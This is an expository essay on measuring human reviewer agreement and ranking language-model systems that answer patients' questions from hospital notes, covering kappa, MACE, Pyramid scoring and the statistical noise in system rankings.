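The figures also depend on what the writer knew. Hegselmann and colleagues had two medical students review 100 patient summaries by doctors and 100 by language models, comparing each with one section of the hospital note. Even though general knowledge was exempt, the students marked 286 phrases in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the models'. *Reverse Probing* (2026), which reuses this data, puts the unsupported text at 7.33% of the doctors' summaries and 2.05% of the models'. But the doctors had treated the patients or could read the rest of the record, so much of what they added was probably true. Hegselmann and colleagues say such additions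 usually shouldn't count as errors.

The students didn't mark any of the 400 phrases as contradicting general medical knowledge, although that label was available. They marked 22 as contradicting the note and the other 378 as unsupported, often because of an extra condition, date or medication. In these summaries, then, the main problem was unsupported detail about the patient rather than errors in general medical knowledge. The central study's third criterion focuses on general knowledge, so it could easily miss such problems.

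Other comparisons find more problems in AI text. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* checked summaries against transcripts of the patients' visits and found added information more often in AI-written summaries than in human-written ones. *CuraView* (2026) cites a comparison of hospital discharge summaries in which language models averaged 2.91 errors per summary and physicians 1.82, though these counts apparently include all errors, not only additions. The conflicting results support *CuraView*'s warning against comparing error rates across different tasks.

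A single verdict on accuracy doesn't show what kind of error an answer contains. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 AI summaries with the patients' records and judged 97 (93%) accurate. The other seven could have contained a false diagnosis or only a harmless general remark. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, avoided part of this problem by counting hallucinations separately from inaccurate statements about what was in the record. For answers to patients, it would also help to count general remarks separately from invented facts about the patient.

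## How often reviewers agree, and why they disagree

Counting general remarks separately from invented facts would help only if reviewers could agree on which is which. Reviewers in the National Library of Medicine's review often disagreed about simpler distinctions. Soni and Demner-Fushman report how often all three reviewers of an answer chose the same label. The other two columns are calculated from their counts of majority labels.

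| Criterion | All three agree | Two agree | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 40.2% | 53.8% | 6.0% |
| Uses the evidence | 66.0% | 31.6% | 2.4% |
| Adds general knowledge | 45.0% | 51.8% | 3.2% |

These figures measure raw agreement, or how often reviewers chose the same label. Another measure of raw agreement is pairwise agreement, the share of all reviewer pairs that gave an answer the same label. Three reviewers make three pairs, all of which match if all three reviewers agree, and one of which matches if only two agree. On whether the answer addressed the question, all three agreed in 40.2% of cases and only two agreed in 53.8%, so pairwise agreement is 40.2% plus a third of 53.8%, or 58.1%.

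### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Two reviewers who ticked "Yes" for every answer without reading it would always agree. Kappa corrects for this by measuring how far reviewers got beyond chance. The version for more than two reviewers is called Fleiss' kappa:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Researchers estimate chance agreement by assuming that reviewers assign labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. For use of evidence, those proportions were 82.6% "Yes", 10.0% "No" and 7.3% "Refutes". The probability that two random reviewers choose the same label is the sum of the squared proportions, so chance agreement is 0.826² + 0.100² + 0.073² = 0.698. The observed pairwise agreement was 0.765, so kappa is (0.765 − 0.698) ÷ (1 − 0.698) = 0.22.

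The same calculation reproduces the published kappas for all three criteria, apart from small rounding differences:

| Criterion | Pairwise agreement | Chance agreement | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 58.1% | 35.9% | 0.347 |
| Uses the evidence | 76.5% | 69.8% | 0.222 |
| Adds general knowledge | 62.2% | 55.1% | 0.159 |

Reviewers agreed most often about evidence, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance. They agreed least often about whether the answer addressed the question. This criterion still has the highest kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, because reviewers spread their judgments more evenly over the three labels.

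Soni and Demner-Fushman call the 0.347 "moderate" agreement. On the scale most researchers use, from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), "moderate" starts at 0.41, so 0.347 and 0.222 are only "fair", and 0.159 is "slight". Landis and Koch chose these terms to describe an example in which two neurologists classified patients with possible multiple sclerosis, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The choice of term therefore matters less than how well the reviewers' labels work when someone relies on them.

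### When agreement is high and kappa is low

Kappa can be low even when reviewers nearly always agree. The statisticians Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990, and Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with tables like these, in which two reviewers each judge 100 items:

| | Balanced labels | Lopsided labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "Yes" | 40 | 80 |
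| Both choose "No" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 15 | 15 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The reviewers disagree 15 times in each column. But when nearly everything deserves a "Yes", reviewers would agree so often by chance that there is little room to do better, and each disagreement lowers the chance-corrected agreement score more.

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked whether a language model had put sensible topic labels and similar tags on 80 health queries. They gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.00 and 0.18 because they found almost all the tags reasonable.

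Soni and Demner-Fushman offer the paradox as a partial explanation for their low kappas on evidence and general knowledge, and they recommend looking at raw agreement as well. This is reasonable, but a low kappa in such cases also reflects the reviewers' trouble agreeing on which items are bad, which raw agreement can hide. In the lopsided column above, raw agreement is 85%, but the two reviewers chose "No" 25 times between them, and only ten of those choices matched a "No" from the other reviewer. That is 40%, compared with 86% in the balanced column. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for positive and negative decisions to make this visible. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which proposes a generalised version of Fleiss' kappa, likewise recommends checking how much each category contributes.

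### Merging three labels into two

Soni and Demner-Fushman also calculated agreement after merging the labels into two groups. They counted "Partially" as "Yes" for addressing the question, "Refutes" as "No" for evidence, and "Conflicting" as "No" for general knowledge. The last column below applies Cicchetti and Feinstein's suggestion to these figures, giving the chance that if one reviewer chose the rarer merged label for an answer, another reviewer did too.

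| Criterion | All three agree | Pairwise agreement | Kappa | Agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.545 | 65% ("No") |
| Uses the evidence | 67.1% | 78.1% | 0.236 | 37% ("No" or "Refutes") |
| Adds general knowledge | 49.2% | 66.1% | 0.147 | 38% ("Yes") |

Agreement on whether an answer addresses the question is much higher when "Yes" and "Partially" are counted as one label. In about 1,000 of the 2,800 answers, the reviewers had disagreed only about which of those two labels to choose. They mostly agreed on whether an answer responded to the question at all, but differed on how fully it did so. Two clinicians who rated AI tools for emergency triage showed a similar pattern in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026). On a six-point scale for relevance, they gave the same score only 32.5% of the time but were within one point of each other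 92.5% of the time.

For general knowledge, merging labels made kappa slightly worse, and lopsided labels can't explain why it is so low. After merging, the two labels split 27% to 73%, about as unevenly as the 77% to 23% for addressing the question, yet kappa is 0.147 for general knowledge and 0.545 for addressing the question. Raw agreement was also poor. When one reviewer found sound general knowledge in an answer, a colleague agreed only 38% of the time, compared with the 27% of the time that reviewers chose that label overall. The reviewers evidently had different ideas of what general knowledge is.

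Merging "Conflicting" with "No" also hides the most serious errors. An answer that contradicts the note is grouped with one that ignores it, and an answer that adds a false medical claim is grouped with one that adds no general knowledge, which is often harmless. In nearly 120 answers, at least one reviewer chose "Conflicting", at least one chose "No", and nobody chose "Yes". These reviewers count as unanimous in the merged figures, although they disagreed about whether the answer contained false information.

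Comparing "Refutes" with all other labels, and "Conflicting" with all other labels, would better show whether reviewers can spot dangerous answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman don't report these comparisons, but their counts limit what the results could be. If one reviewer chose "Refutes", the chance that another did too was between 16% and 49%. For "Conflicting", it was between 13% and 38%, and at least 199 of the 319 "Conflicting" labels came from a reviewer whose two colleagues both chose something else. A single "Conflicting" label is therefore a reason to look at an answer again, but not strong evidence that the answer is wrong.

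### The meningitis case

The guidelines' example of a friend with viral meningitis shows how careful reviewers can choose different labels. The writer asks whether it is normal to feel worse again, whether this could be a relapse, and whether the friend should go back to hospital. The system replies that the illness "can have a fluctuating course" and that she should contact her healthcare provider if her symptoms are severe.

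| Criterion | Label in the guidelines | Another defensible label | Reason for the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | Yes | Partially | The answer doesn't mention relapse, and says nothing definite about going back to hospital |
| Uses the evidence | Refutes | Yes | Hospital staff wrote that a virus was the likely cause |
| Adds general knowledge | No | Yes | The note doesn't describe how the illness usually progresses |

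The evidence label may depend on how far the reviewer reads. The diagnosis of aseptic meningitis comes in the middle of the excerpt, and a reviewer who notices that this differs from the system's term, "viral meningitis", may choose "Refutes", as the guidelines do. Staff mention the likely virus only at the end, and a reviewer who gives weight to that passage will find that the note supports the system's diagnosis.

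Reviewers may disagree about the general-knowledge label for a different reason. The system begins its answer with "Based on the discharge summary excerpt", so a reviewer who trusts this may assume that the note mentions the fluctuating course. A reviewer who checks the note will find that it doesn't, and can choose "Yes" because the remark is general medical information. A third might choose "Conflicting", since that label covers made-up information and the system presents its remark as coming from the note.

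Two students would disagree on all three criteria if one followed the guidelines and the other chose the alternative each time, even though neither had been careless.

### Agreement in other reviews

Soni and Demner-Fushman consider their level of agreement normal for open-ended medical texts. They cite other work with modest to low agreement, including a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues in which people evaluated consultation notes written by software. They also note that specialists disagree when they interpret the same clinical material. In an example from Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline finding.

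HealthBench is a useful comparison because its reviewers were physicians and chose between only two labels. They decided that a response met a criterion 77.0% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases, giving a kappa of about 0.36. This is lower than the 0.545 for medical students using two labels to judge whether an answer addressed the question, but well above the students' results for evidence and general knowledge. The tasks differ too much to show which group reviews better, but using physicians doesn't guarantee high agreement.

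Physicians agree more when what they are asked to judge has a clear answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, and raw agreement was 84.1%. They agreed far less about how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.208.

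In *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), clinicians judged answers based on full hospital records, which came closer to the task in the National Library of Medicine's review. Nine clinicians ranked six language models' answers to 303 requests, such as summarising a patient's last check-up, without knowing which model had written which answer. For 50 of the requests, three clinicians ranked the same answers. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. Leaving ties aside, two clinicians put a pair of answers in the same order about 72% of the time. That is not very high, considering that the models' share of correct answers ranged from 32% for a small open model to between 60% and 65% for the best versions of GPT-4.

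Some studies report higher figures mainly because they use a more generous measure. Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, describe MedAESQA, a set of answers and expert labels from the 2024 BioGen competition. They define agreement as the percentage of reviewers who chose the majority label:

| What reviewers judged | Label | Agreement |
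|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is acceptable | Yes | 90% |
| | No | 76% |
| Relevance of a sentence | Required | 72% |
| | Borderline | 47% |
| | Unnecessary | 48% |
| | Inappropriate | 51% |
| Relation of a cited abstract to a sentence | Supporting | 82% |
| | Contradicting | 68% |
| | Neutral | 60% |
| | Not relevant | 100% |

With three reviewers, a two-to-one vote already counts as 67% on this measure. The National Library of Medicine's review would score about 78% for addressing the question, 88% for evidence and 81% for general knowledge. The judgments that would score 81% have a kappa of only 0.159. MedAESQA's figures are more informative when compared with each other. When labeling sentences, reviewers agreed most about which ones an answer needs and much less about which ones might harm a patient. They also agreed more about supporting abstracts than about contradicting ones.

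Averaging scores can also make reviewers look more consistent. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports a reliability between 0.748 and 0.940 for the average score of five experts, depending on what they rated. The equivalent range for a single expert is about 0.37 to 0.76, which is fairer to compare with a kappa.

Agreement depends on the answers as well as on the reviewers. In HealthBench, physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad responses and split over borderline ones. This pattern is partly inevitable because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same votes to measure both quality and agreement, but it remained, in weaker form, when they left out the vote they were trying to predict. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians checked the same responses from 11 models against up to 30 criteria each. The groups agreed poorly on about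 29% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models with the highest agreement. A study can therefore have higher agreement simply because it tested systems whose answers are easier to judge.

### Unclear rules

Some disagreements in the National Library of Medicine's review probably come from the rubric. It has no rule for which evidence label to choose when the note supports one claim and refutes another, or for whether an everyday medical remark counts as general knowledge. Adding rules for these cases and correcting the meningitis example would be the natural fix.

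Some evidence suggests that narrower questions help reviewers agree. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), actors playing patients consulted primary care physicians and two AI systems. In ten scenarios, two actors each went through the same case, so the researchers could check whether the physicians and AI systems ranked in the same order both times. With case-specific checklists, the rankings were moderately to very similar (Kendall's tau between 0.545 and 0.915). With general ratings, agreement varied more and was poor for explaining information clearly and addressing the patient's concerns. But each actor had a separate conversation, so some of the differences may reflect what the physician or system said rather than how reviewers judged it.

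Reviewers can disagree even when they have detailed instructions. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, clinicians used several pages of guidelines to answer a fixed list of questions from hospital notes. When both clinicians answered a question, they gave the same answer 92.1% of the time. But for 24% of the questions, only one of them thought the question was relevant to the patient. If these count as disagreements, agreement falls to about 70%.

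HealthBench data also suggest that clearer rules would reduce disagreement only modestly. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgment, but such wording explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between individual criteria explained 4% to 7%. However, HealthBench's criteria were already fairly specific and offered only two labels. Clearer rules could help more when a rubric's labels overlap. Researchers could test this by giving half the reviewers the old rules and half the new ones for the same 100 answers.

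### Differences in medical knowledge

A reviewer who doesn't know how doctors treat pneumonia can check whether the note mentions pneumonia, but can't reliably judge what a system adds about it. This may be one reason agreement on general knowledge was so low. The obvious remedies are to choose reviewers who know the subject, let others look things up, and let them say when they are unsure.

In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios and chose the more realistic one or called them comparable. One, a gastroenterologist, chose "comparable" 22 times, mostly for illnesses outside that specialty. Fleiss' kappa for all three was −0.06, slightly worse than chance, although their raw agreement was substantial. When the researchers kept only the 19 scenarios in which the gastroenterologist stated a preference, agreement rose sharply. They conclude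 that the gastroenterologist lacked confidence rather than held a different view. That is plausible, but removing one reviewer's undecided verdicts would tend to raise agreement whatever the reason for them.

In HealthBench, physicians were no more likely to agree with each other when they worked within their own specialty, but this evidence is weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. They have better evidence that a few unusually strict or lenient physicians caused little of the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

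### Missed details

Sometimes one reviewer notices an error that the others miss. A reviewer who checks only that staff gave antibiotics promptly, and not why, could easily miss the false claim about precautionary antibiotics. The published labels don't show how often only one reviewer noticed an error.

Requiring reviewers to point to the evidence should help them agree. In MedAESQA, reviewers had to justify their label by copying a passage from the cited abstract. This makes them look for the evidence and lets others check whether they understood it. But Gupta and colleagues didn't compare reviewers with and without this rule, so its effect on agreement is unknown.

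Adding a reviewer settles most split votes, as the German benchmark found, but it can settle them wrongly. If two reviewers overlook a false claim and one catches it, a fourth who also overlooks it will confirm the mistake. It would be safer for an experienced physician to check every answer that only one reviewer labeled "Refutes" or "Conflicting". The National Library of Medicine's review had at most about 650 such answers, so this would be a small addition to the 8,400 reviews the students had already done. At the four minutes per answer that Bologna and colleagues' physicians needed, it would take about 43 hours.

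Reviewers may also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement there comes from physicians who would have judged differently on another day. Giving each reviewer a few answers again some weeks later would show this, and also whether discussing the rules could help, because two reviewers can't agree reliably if each is inconsistent.

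### Uncertain medicine and missing information

When the medical evidence is unclear, good doctors can reach different conclusions, and a rubric shouldn't force them to agree. It would be best to publish every reviewer's labels, so that others can see which answers the reviewers disagreed on.

The evidence from HealthBench suggests that this problem is smaller than it seems. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked which conversations involved real medical uncertainty and which lacked information or were ambiguously worded. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the graders disagreed:

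| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how often physicians disagreed, perhaps because they can agree that a response should admit it. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Physicians may fill in missing details with different assumptions and judge the response by them.

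Patients' questions about their hospital stays often leave out information that reviewers need. In the meningitis case, the reviewer doesn't know how much worse the friend feels or whether her fever has returned. A reviewer who imagines a mild headache may find the system's advice sufficient, while one who imagines a high fever may want it to tell her to return to hospital. Researchers could ask reviewers what information they needed, then add it to the case or tell everyone to make the same assumption. For a post on a public forum, they usually have to use a shared assumption because nobody can ask the writer.

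No one has tested whether adding the missing context reduces disagreement. The HealthBench result is a correlation, and conversations with missing context may be harder to judge for other reasons too. Even if missing context does cause disagreement, the three types of conversation explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would probably remain if the cases were clearer.

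## Turning labels into scores and system rankings

Reviewers will still disagree on some labels however clear the cases are, so researchers have to combine conflicting labels to compare systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman turned each label into a number, then ranked the systems separately on each criterion.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Addresses the question | Yes 2, Partially 1, No 0 |
| Uses the evidence | Yes 1, No 0, Refutes −1 |
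| Adds general knowledge | Yes 1, No 0, Conflicting −1 |

Take the invented answer that correctly described the mother's low oxygen, pneumonia and antibiotics but then claimed that she did not get better. Three reviewers might label it like this:

| Criterion | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | Partially (1) | 5 |
| Uses the evidence | Yes (1) | Yes (1) | Refutes (−1) | 1 |
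| Adds general knowledge | No (0) | No (0) | Conflicting (−1) | −1 |

The point values reflect a judgment about how bad each fault is. On evidence, an answer loses as many points for contradicting the note as it gains for using it correctly, and ignoring the note scores zero. If reviewers always agreed, a system with 90 supported answers and ten refuted ones would get 240 points. So would a system with 80 supported answers and 20 that ignored the note, although patients would probably be safer with the second. If each "Refutes" label subtracted three points instead of one, the first system would drop to 180. For general knowledge, the scale also gives credit for sound additions, and whether they deserve it is debatable.

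### Adding the points: Pyramid

Soni and Demner-Fushman call their first method Pyramid. It adds up the three reviewers' points, weighting each reviewer equally. A system's 100 answers can receive up to 600 points for addressing the question.

The name comes from research on summaries, where a fact counts for more if more people consider it important. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, adapted the idea to question answering. They asked nine people to mark facts as "vital" or "okay", and weighted each fact by its number of "vital" votes. The hospital review has no list of weighted facts and uses only the principle of adding up opinions.

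Adding the scores preserves a minority view, since the lone "Refutes" in the example lowers the evidence score from 3 to 1. But the total doesn't show what went wrong, because one "Yes" and two "No" labels would also give 1.

### Estimating whom to trust: MACE

The second method, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), gives more weight to reviewers who seem reliable. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed it in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013) for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where some paid workers click through tasks without reading them.

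MACE assumes that each answer has one true label, and that all labels are equally likely to be the true one. It also assumes that each reviewer has a fixed reliability, the probability that they give an answer proper attention. In this model, reviewers always choose the true label when they pay attention, and otherwise guess according to a personal habit, such as nearly always ticking "Yes", regardless of the answer's content.

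Nobody knows the true labels or the reliabilities, so the software estimates both together:

1. It starts with random values for each reviewer's reliability and guessing habit.
2. For each answer, it calculates how probable each true label is, given those values and the labels the reviewers chose.
3. It updates the reviewers' values. Those who often chose the probable label become more reliable.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, 50 times in the original experiments.

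Hovy and colleagues ran their model from 100 random starting points and kept the solution that best fit the observed labels. They also tried a version in which they assumed that most reviewers were either very careful or hardly trying.

On three sets of Mechanical Turk labels for which experts had supplied the right answers, MACE was correct 93%, 94% and 99% of the time, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for a majority vote. MACE was also better at identifying good workers than a measure of how often each worker agreed with others. In the second version, its reliability estimates correlated with workers' actual accuracy at 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the agreement measure.

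Medical students who have passed a calibration round may disagree sincerely, rather than because some of them are guessing. MACE assumes that annotators who aren't guessing give the correct label. It therefore cannot represent a careful reviewer who is strict about what counts as a full answer, and would treat some of that reviewer's labels as guesses. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that attentive people also make mistakes, and *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a study of filtering out careless annotators, describes the assumption as an intentional simplification.

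### How one vote can beat two

MACE can overrule a majority. Suppose that reviewers A, B and C from the example are all 60% reliable and that, when guessing, they choose "Yes" 90% of the time, "No" 7% and "Refutes" 3%. If the true label is "Yes", each reviewer has a 96% chance of choosing it (60% from attention, plus 90% of the remaining 40% from guessing) and a 1.2% chance of choosing "Refutes". The same reasoning gives the other rows:

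| True label | Probability of the votes Yes, Yes, Refutes | Probability of this true label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.012 = 0.0111 | 12% |
| No | 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.012 = 0.0016 | 2% |
| Refutes | 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.612 = 0.0793 | 86% |

MACE would choose "Refutes", although two of three equally reliable reviewers said "Yes", because under these habits two careless "Yes" votes are fairly likely while careless reviewers rarely choose "Refutes".

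The result also depends on MACE's assumption that all true labels are equally common. If MACE started instead from the actual shares of the labels in the review (83% "Yes", 10% "No" and 7% "Refutes"), the probability of "Refutes" would fall to about 38% and "Yes" would become the most probable label.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two methods' counts for rare labels:

| Label | Answers by majority vote | Answers by MACE |
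|---|---|---|
| Refutes (evidence) | 101 (3.6%) | 393 (14.0%) |
| No (evidence) | 159 (5.7%) | 369 (13.2%) |
| Conflicting (general knowledge) | 40 (1.4%) | 224 (8.0%) |
| Yes (general knowledge) | 583 (20.8%) | 950 (33.9%) |

Under MACE's assumptions, it only assigns labels that at least one reviewer gave. At least 292 of its 393 "Refutes" labels and 184 of its 224 "Conflicting" labels must therefore rest on a single reviewer's vote. The counts also imply that MACE assigned "Refutes" in between 76% and 95% of the cases where at least one reviewer chose it.

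MACE may be right about many of these answers, but without a physician's check, neither 3.6% nor 14.0% is a trustworthy estimate of how often the systems contradicted the note. It is better to quote both figures than either one alone.

### The rankings hardly change

The two methods disagree about many answers but rank the systems similarly. Soni and Demner-Fushman compared the rankings using Kendall's tau and found values from 0.69 to 0.96. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.96 means that the methods order about eight of the 378 pairs of systems differently. The lowest value, 0.69, was for the general-knowledge criterion and means that they order about 59 pairs differently.

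This agreement is possible because a ranking depends only on how the systems compare with each other. If MACE multiplied every system's count of refuted answers by four, the order would stay the same.

Soni and Demner-Fushman also simulated reviews with fewer labels by giving MACE only some of them. On whether answers addressed the question, its ranking of systems had a tau of 0.94 with the Pyramid ranking when it used all three labels per answer, 0.91 with two and 0.96 with one. They attribute such small differences to the random choice of labels. With only one label per answer, MACE has no others to compare and uses that label unchanged, so the tau of 0.96 shows that 100 labels per system give nearly the same ranking as 300.

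That test is easier to pass because the 100 labels are among the 300, so a mistake in any of the 100 affects both rankings and makes them more alike. If reviewers' errors were independent, comparing one reviewer per answer with three new reviewers would make the typical gap between a system's two scores about 40% larger.

Studies with separate reviewers are more convincing. The information retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees had three people judge which documents were relevant to each of 50 search topics. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on only 30% to 49% of the documents that either considered relevant. Yet according to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), rankings of search systems based on different people's judgments generally had correlations above 0.9.

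Lin and Demner-Fushman found something similar when they compared the official ranking in three question-answering competitions with rankings based on each of their nine judges. The average tau was between 0.88 and 0.92. Combining two judges represented the whole group's views better than using one, but adding more did not significantly improve this.

The agreement is not always so high. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), a second person reassessed 28 combinations of search topic and language. Tau between the system rankings from the two sets of judgements was 0.83 to 0.88 for Chinese, but the paper reports only that it exceeded 0.50 across all languages and measures. With so few topics, chance also has a larger effect.

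Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, tested whether rankings are steadier when scores use the probability of each label instead of a single chosen label. In the example above, their method would turn 86% "Refutes" and 12% "Yes" into a score of about −0.74, where MACE's label gives −1 and a majority vote gives 1. To test steadiness, they left out some reviewers and checked how much the ranking changed.

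Their method gave the steadiest rankings on a set of chatbot answers where reviewers were unanimous only 16.6% of the time. All the methods gave perfectly stable rankings on two other datasets, but each had only two systems to rank. A majority vote was slightly steadier on a small set of medical summaries. The choice of method seems to matter most when reviewers disagree a lot and there are enough labels to learn each reviewer's habits.

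### Why noisy labels can still rank systems

Random errors partly cancel out in an average. On the scale from 0 to 2 for addressing the question, the 8,400 judgments average 1.22, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of judgments. If all judgments were independent:

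- For one answer with three judgments, it would be 0.80 ÷ √3 = 0.46.
- For one system with 300 judgments, it would be 0.80 ÷ √300 = 0.05.

An error of 0.46 is nearly a quarter of the scale, so three labels are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular answer is good enough to send. Scores with an error of 0.05 are precise enough to separate a good system from a bad one. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, found the same contrast in a competition with 59 sets of answers. The correlation between scores based on one judge and scores based on several was 0.987 when averaged over all questions, but 0.870 for single questions.

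The judgments in the hospital review are not independent, however. Three reviewers of one answer partly repeat the same information, because a bad answer tends to get three low labels. The published agreement figures suggest that a system's 300 judgments are worth roughly 130 to 180 independent ones, which raises its standard error to 0.06 or 0.07. (For one answer, 0.46 overstates the random part, because it counts real differences between answers as noise. Reviewers' disagreement alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, but any error they share comes on top of that.)

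With a single reviewer per answer, a system's standard error would be 0.08. Tripling the number of reviewers therefore reduces it by a quarter at most, which helps explain why the simulated cheaper reviews did so well. Using the same 300 judgments on 300 different cases would lower the error to about 0.05. But someone would have to prepare the extra cases, and having only one label per answer would make it impossible to measure how often reviewers agree.

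Neighbouring systems remain hard to tell apart. If the 28 averages were spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.8, each system would be only 0.04 from the next, which is less than one standard error. Such a ranking would reliably separate the top systems from the bottom ones, but not 12th place from 13th.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated the effect of such noise in a similarly structured dataset, which had 100 summaries from each of 17 systems and three expert judgments per summary. By repeatedly resampling the data, they found that chance would put about 4.5% of system pairs in the wrong order. At that rate, about 17 of the 378 pairs in the hospital review would be wrong. They also calculated that reliably ordering two systems of nearly equal quality would take too many judgments to be practical.

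Strict reviewers can also introduce error if they judge some systems more than others. Soni and Demner-Fushman don't report how they distributed the answers among the 26 students. If each student judged all 28 answers to the same case, a strict student would affect every system alike. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examines how such assignments affect the stability of rankings in machine translation.

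### Errors that every reviewer shares

An error that all reviewers make doesn't shrink as their number grows. The doubtful "Refutes" label in the guidelines' meningitis example could cause one.

Suppose this example led reviewers to mark a system's answers as refuted in five of the 100 cases because they correctly paraphrased a diagnosis. With three labels per case, 15 labels would change from 1 to −1, and the system would lose 30 points, or 0.1 per judgment. That is about three times the standard error for evidence (0.03 if judgments are independent). A system that copied the note's wording would lose no points and could rank above a better one. Adding more reviewers trained in the same way would not correct this error.

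Comparing Pyramid with MACE can't reveal this problem, because both use the same labels. MACE could make it worse. If two students followed the guidelines and a third read to the end of the note and chose "Yes", MACE might rate the third as less reliable and give that student's other answers less weight. Bonagiri and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since it also assumes that reviewers err independently. Wei and Jia's 4.5% leaves out shared errors too, because they define a system's true quality as the average of an unlimited number of human judgments.

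To find errors the students share, researchers need labels from people who didn't learn the rubric from the same examples. Practising clinicians could rate a sample of the answers using corrected guidelines. If the systems' ranking changed by more than chance would explain, the students' common training would be one likely reason.

### Hard cases separate systems better

Soni and Demner-Fushman also averaged each case's points over all 28 systems. They called the lowest-scoring quarter of cases difficult and the highest-scoring quarter easy. The systems' scores differed more on difficult cases than on easy ones for all three criteria.

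The scoring range partly determines how much systems' scores can vary. A system can earn at most six points per case for addressing the question. If the average is 5.5, nearly every system must score close to the maximum, and the standard deviation can't exceed 1.7. If the average is 3, the standard deviation can be as high as 3.

Cases can also be too hard to be useful. In the competitions that Lin and Demner-Fushman studied, the median system scored zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. Such questions can't show which of the weaker systems is better. Cases are most useful for ranking when some systems handle them well and others don't.

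Scores can also vary on a case because its question is ambiguous and reviewers interpret it differently, so researchers should check that reviewers agree reasonably well on a case before treating it as a good test. They also need to update the selection, since cases that were hard for these systems may be easy for current ones. A set of deliberately hard cases would make every system look worse than it would be in ordinary use, so a hospital that wants to know how often patients would get a good answer also needs a random sample of real questions.

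## Testing automatic metrics against the review

Once the 28 systems had human rankings, Soni and Demner-Fushman could check whether software would have put them in the same order. If it would, developers could compare new systems in minutes instead of organising thousands of reviews. The test works like this:

1. Software scores each of the 2,800 answers, for example by comparing it with the clinician's answer to the same question.
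2. The researchers average each system's scores over its 100 cases and rank the 28 systems by that average.
3. They compare this ranking with the human ranking for one criterion, such as whether the answers address the question.
4. They repeat the comparison for each metric, all three criteria and both ways of combining the reviewers' labels, Pyramid and MACE.

The comparison uses rankings instead of raw scores because the scales differ. One metric's scores range from 19% to 43% across the systems, while a system's total human score for addressing the question can range from 0 to 600. Also, a developer choosing between systems mainly wants to know which one is better.

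### Kendall's tau for 28 systems

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by checking every pair of systems:

- Tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

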